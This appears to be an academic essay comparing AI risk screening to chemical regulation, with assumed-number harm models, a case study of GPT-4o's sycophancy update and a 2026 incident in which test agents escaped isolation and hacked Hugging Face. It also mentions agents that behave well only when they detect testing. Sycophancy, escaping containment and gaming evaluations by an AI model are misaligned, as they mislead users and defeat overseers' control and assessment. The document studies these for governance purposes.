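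Others have worked on parts of this. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, draw on public health and climate change for principles on when governments should intervene under deep uncertainty. Osogami comes closest by proposing a limit on how many actions an agent may take in a row. He prefers this to a limit on training compute because agents increasingly get their abilities from computation they do while working. He also sees no good way to measure that computation, since an agent can store the results of one run and reuse them in the next. His rule covers only autonomy, and the study for the Joint Research Centre covers only reach. Annex XIII of the AI Act lists several such properties but gives no method for combining them.

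### A trial with assumed numbers

A simple way to combine them is

harm = r × N × (D + W)

Here r is the number of serious harms per user per day, N is the number of users, D is the number of days until somebody detects the fault, and W is the number of days it then takes to withdraw the system.

The table compares an assistant hosted on its developer's own computers with a smaller model whose weights the developer has published. All the figures are assumptions. After the developer withdraws support for the published model, its number of users halves every year, so its total use from then on equals 527 days of use by the original number of users.

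| | Hosted assistant | Published model |
|---|---|---|
| Users (N) | 100 million | 2 million |
| Serious harms per user per day (r) | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 10 million |
| Days to detect (D) | 30 | 30 |
| Days to withdraw (W) | 1 | 527 |
| Total harms | 310 | 111 |
| Harms per million users | 3.1 | 56 |

The published model causes 18 times as much harm per user, entirely because it takes longer to withdraw. The hosted assistant still causes more harm in total because it has 50 times as many users. The totals would be equal if the published model had about 5.6 million users.

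The developer of the hosted assistant would gain almost nothing by withdrawing it faster, because detection takes 30 of the 31 days. For the published model, halving the detection time would prevent less than 3% of the harm.

These results depend heavily on D, which is also the hardest of the four numbers to know in advance. If a harm is obvious in each case, people might recognise the fault once 20 users have been harmed. The hosted assistant, with 10 cases a day, would reach that number in two days, and the published model, with one case every five days, would take 100 days. A slow change in what people believe or can do for themselves might take five years to show up.

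| When somebody detects the fault | Harms from hosted assistant | Harms from published model |
|---|---|---|
| After 20 recognisable cases | 30 | 125 |
| After 30 days | 310 | 111 |
| After five years | 18,270 | 471 |

In the first row, a larger audience does not increase the harm before detection, because it only makes the 20 cases arrive sooner. The total harm then depends on whether the model can be withdrawn, and the published model does four times as much harm with a fiftieth of the users. In the last row, the total depends almost entirely on the number of users. A regulator should therefore care most about published weights if it worries about sudden, visible harm, and about popular products if it worries about slow, invisible harm.

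Irreversibility increases harm less for AI than persistence does for chemicals. Doubling a chemical's half-life can quadruple the exposure that remains after a late ban. Publishing a model's weights mainly slows withdrawal, and doubling the withdrawal time W at most doubles the harm.

The formula has no separate term for autonomy, which acts mostly by raising r. In the earlier example of an agent that sometimes goes wrong, it took about nine times as many faulty actions when a person checked its work every 100 actions instead of every 10. If r rises in proportion, the hosted assistant's harms rise from 310 to nearly 2,800.

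Assuming that r is the same for both models favors the published one. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) explains that safety training is the only safeguard that still applies once weights are public, and so treats the remaining risk as depending largely on whether that training survives retraining by others. Someone who removes the safety training could raise r for every later user of that copy.

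However, some of the harm would happen anyway. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), experts broadly agree that the risks of open models should count only to the extent that they exceed those of existing alternatives. If the 2 million users would otherwise run a different open model with the same fault, the extra harm is zero.

Keeping r and N separate also avoids misreading incident records later. In a case study of chatbots and self-harm, *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) estimates that incidents rose between two periods but use rose much faster, so each use became safer while total harm grew. If use triples and r falls by half, total harm still rises by 50%, so a developer could correctly report that its chatbot is safer per use even as a hospital sees more patients.

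### The sycophancy update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began to release an update to GPT-4o, the model behind its chatbot ChatGPT. The update made the model sycophantic. Besides flattering users, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the sequence of events:

- 24–25 April: OpenAI releases the update to users.
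- 27 April: The company concludes that something is wrong, and late that night changes the model's standing instructions to reduce the effect.
- 28 April: It begins to restore the earlier version, which takes about 24 hours.

By 29 April, The Decoder (2025) reported that the rollback was complete for free users and would be complete for paying users later that day.

The update had done well in OpenAI's tests before release, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. The safety tests mostly covered direct harm by malicious users, and none of the tests used to decide on the release measured sycophancy. A few expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the other results were positive. OpenAI now thinks several changes that had each looked beneficial alone combined to cause the problem. One was to train the model on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down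 ratings, which can favour agreeable answers.

At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Nobody knows how many of them the update harmed. If all of them had used it every day, the rate assumed above would give 50 serious harms a day, or about 250 over five days. If OpenAI had instead published the model's weights to the same audience, and the number of users had halved each year, the total would have been about 26,500, so on these assumptions being able to withdraw the update easily prevented about 99% of the harms.

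A screen for reach would have flagged the update, but also every other update to ChatGPT. OpenAI had made five major changes to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year. If the faulty update is among the five and the others were harmless, four of the five flags would have been false alarms, and there would have been many more false alarms if minor updates also count.

With false alarms at that rate, blocking every flagged release would be absurd, but the false alarms would be tolerable if a flag only slowed the release. Suppose OpenAI had first given the update to 1% of its users, and had needed 15 days to notice the fault and one more to remove it. Exposure would have been 80 million user-days instead of 2.5 billion, about 97% less. But a gradual release reduces harm only if somebody is looking for signs of it, and OpenAI's small trial had already failed to reveal the fault because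 the company was measuring whether people liked the model.

Reach would have been more useful here for deciding how much weight OpenAI should give its testers' doubts. Releasing an update when most results are good and a few testers are uneasy is reasonable for a product with a thousand users, but the same unease could justify a week's delay when there are hundreds of millions. OpenAI drew a similar lesson. It wrote that there is "no such thing as a 'small' launch" and said it would block future releases because of such doubts.

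The event is weaker evidence for a hazard-agnostic screen than it first appears. OpenAI's guidelines already discouraged sycophancy, and its staff had discussed the risk for some time. In the European Environment Agency's terms, the people deciding on the release lacked knowledge that others in the company partly had. A longer list of hazards would have been enough to catch this fault, whereas no list in 1973 could have included ozone depletion. OpenAI has since added sycophancy to its tests.

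### The agents that left their test in July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped a supposedly isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

The trial formula gives the wrong answer here because the agents had no users in the ordinary sense, so N and the predicted harm are both zero. For an agent, N should be the number of people or systems it could affect, and an assessor would have to estimate that number assuming the isolation fails. The AI Act's count of registered users has the same flaw.

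A screen for autonomy would have flagged the test, because the agents could take many steps without a person approving them, but only if the screen applied before release. There was no release, so a rule that starts when the public gets access, like one that starts when a chemical comes on the market, would have come too late.

But the screen would also have flagged nearly every test of this kind, because testing whether agents can carry out an attack by themselves requires letting them act by themselves. As far as is publicly known, most such tests do not end in a break-in, so most of the flags would be false alarms. A flag would still be worth having if it only required stronger isolation and a person watching who could stop the test, because those precautions are a small burden compared with the harm of an attack on another company.

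Hacking was on OpenAI's list of hazards, and the company was testing for it at the time, so the event does not show that such lists are too short. The failure was in containing a known danger. A screen for autonomy could have prompted more care, but so could the results of any earlier hacking test.

### Properties of a molecule and settings of a product

A company can change an AI agent's autonomy in an afternoon and its reach in a week without changing the model, whereas changing a chemical's half-life means making a different chemical. A screen of the model alone would therefore measure properties that depend on how people use it.

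A chemical's half-life also depends on its surroundings. The tyre chemical 6-PPDQ, for instance, lasts far longer in soil without oxygen than in stream water. Regulators deal with this by specifying test conditions, and they could do the same for AI by assessing each product with the tools and permissions its users will have.

Being able to change how long an agent persists is also an advantage, because a regulator can order a company to make its agents stop, which it can't do with PCBs that degrade too slowly. Zittrain suggests that an agent should stop after a certain number of steps until a person restarts it, an idea he takes from internet routing. Every packet of data carries a "time to live", a limit on how many times routers may pass it on, and a router discards any packet that reaches the limit. Without this, badly routed packets could circulate forever. He also suggests giving some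 kinds of agent larger allowances and making the limit visible to others. A website could then treat an agent with a million steps left with more suspicion than one with fifty.

A limit on a model's autonomy works only where somebody can enforce it. Anyone who runs a published model can remove the limit, so an assessor should assume that some users will give the model as much autonomy as it can handle. Persistence rules for chemicals contain a similar assumption, since a substance counts as persistent if it exceeds the cutoff in any one medium.

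### Models that change

Bogen notes, among other differences, that AI models keep multiplying and that small changes can alter how safe they are, while the set of chemicals is more or less finite. For example, an assessment of GPT-4o from early April 2025 would have stopped applying when OpenAI updated the model later that month, and would have applied again only after OpenAI rolled the update back.

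A better argument against relying only on hazard tests is that each new version of a model needs new ones. The April update changed how GPT-4o behaved, but not how many people used ChatGPT, how much the model could do on its own, or who held the weights. An assessment of these other properties might stay valid through several versions. It would need to be redone when the company gave the model new tools, let it act without approval or published its weights, but these are deliberate decisions that a company could report.

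### Multiplying the benefits too

If a model does each user more good than harm, doubling the number of users doubles the net benefit, so reach alone does not show whether a release is worthwhile. *The Epidemiology of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which also compares AI to pollution, warns that the comparison may make AI use look like a disease. More exposure to AI does not always mean more harm, and many uses are neither strictly harmful nor strictly beneficial. By contrast, nobody benefits from having PCBs in their blood, although people did benefit from the electrical transformers that contained them.

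The objection is right about reach and mostly right about autonomy, but it does not apply to irreversibility in the same way. Being able to withdraw a system is very valuable if the system turns out badly, and has little downside if it turns out well, because nobody then needs to withdraw it.

Suppose a model has a 90% chance of producing benefits worth 10 a year, and a 10% chance of doing damage worth 60 a year. People would use it for five years, and any fault would come to light after one. If the developer can withdraw it at that point, its expected value is

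0.9 × 50 − 0.1 × 60 = 39

If nobody can withdraw it, the damage continues for all five years, and the expected value is

0.9 × 50 − 0.1 × 300 = 15

The model is worth releasing either way, but the ability to withdraw it adds 24. Publishing the weights is the better choice only if it brings at least that much extra benefit. It might, because open weights help research and, as the *International AI Safety Report* notes, make it easier for outsiders to find flaws. If outsiders find the flaw before it does much damage, publishing could be the better choice.

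The European Environment Agency adds that regulators should examine the claimed benefits as carefully as the risks. A developer who wants credit for benefiting millions of people should have to show that those benefits exist, just as critics have to show harm.

### Flagging nearly everything

The best-known AI systems have hundreds of millions of users, and companies are selling more of them as agents. A screen would flag almost all of these systems if it required only one strong amplifier, and fewer if it required two.

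| Illustrative system | Reach | Autonomy | Hard to withdraw | One amplifier is enough | Two needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popular hosted chatbot | High | Low | No | Flagged | Not flagged |
| Popular hosted coding agent | High | High | No | Flagged | Flagged |
| Popular published model | High | Up to the user | Yes | Flagged | Flagged |
| Agents in an isolated test | None | High | No | Flagged | Not flagged |
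| One clinic's hosted note-taker | Low | Low | No | Not flagged | Not flagged |

ChatGPT in April 2025 belongs in the first row, and OpenAI's agents in July 2026 belong in the fourth. The stricter rule would have missed both. CFCs also had one property to an extreme degree and lacked the other, so the EU's rule for very persistent and very bioaccumulative chemicals missed them.

A high rate of flags matters less when there are few systems to review. One mass screening flagged 3% of 95,000 chemicals, a list of nearly 3,000. There are perhaps a few dozen leading AI models, so flagging all of them would produce a much shorter list. The workload would come from updates, since each could need a new review. A regulator could limit it by reviewing only updates that change a model's tools, autonomy or release.

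If a list contains every leading model, a regulator still can't tell from it where to start. A ranking by estimated exposure, N × (D + W), would be more useful for that than a cutoff. The ranking doesn't require r, so regulators could make it without knowing what the harm is, but they would have to guess D, and the trial shows that different guesses can reverse the order. Bogen's warning about default assumptions applies here, because a company with a popular hosted product would want regulators to assume quick detection, and a company that publishes its weights would want them to assume slow detection.

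### What developers can do with a flag

Developers can use a hazard test to find out what to repair. Once OpenAI knew that GPT-4o was sycophantic, it could change the training and test the result. It would not have known what to fix in the model if it had known only that ChatGPT had 500 million users.

Developers can still respond to a flag by changing the release, for example by starting with fewer users, reducing the number of steps an agent may take, keeping the previous version ready to restore, or delaying publication of the weights. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* describes the staged release of GLM-5.3, an open-weight model. Its developer first let vetted security partners test the model in controlled settings, then gave wider access through an API, and published the full weights only when the safety evaluations were complete. It did this because of known dangers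 from uses that could be either helpful or harmful, but the same steps would also have given it time to notice an unexpected danger.

Osogami describes a weakness of hazard tests, which is that some agents may recognise that they are being tested and behave well until they are in use. A good result would then falsely reassure developers, who would see no reason to set any limits. A limit on the number of steps would still restrict such an agent, because it doesn't depend on how the agent behaved in the test.

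This supports using both methods rather than replacing one with the other. A developer who knew only the amplifiers would limit good and bad systems equally, because they couldn't tell them apart.

### Limits on AI and free expression

Generative AI systems produce text and images and help people find information. As Bogen points out, limits on them can affect free expression in a way that limits on industrial chemicals do not. If a government could keep a chatbot from reaching more than a million people, it could use that power against a chatbot whose answers it disliked.

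A screen based on amplifiers is less dangerous than a list of hazards in one respect. Officials can count users or steps without judging what a system says, but they would have to judge it to enforce a rule against manipulation or misinformation. A neutral rule can still restrict speech, and a cap on users would limit how many people may consult a source of information, even if officials applied it fairly. Publishing weights may also be a form of expression, or at least of scientific communication, and banning it would affect researchers as well as companies.

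The objection is therefore strongest against limits on reach and on publishing weights. It is weak against a rule that an agent must stop for a person's approval after paying a certain number of invoices, because that rule limits what the agent does with other people's money and leaves everyone free to ask it anything.
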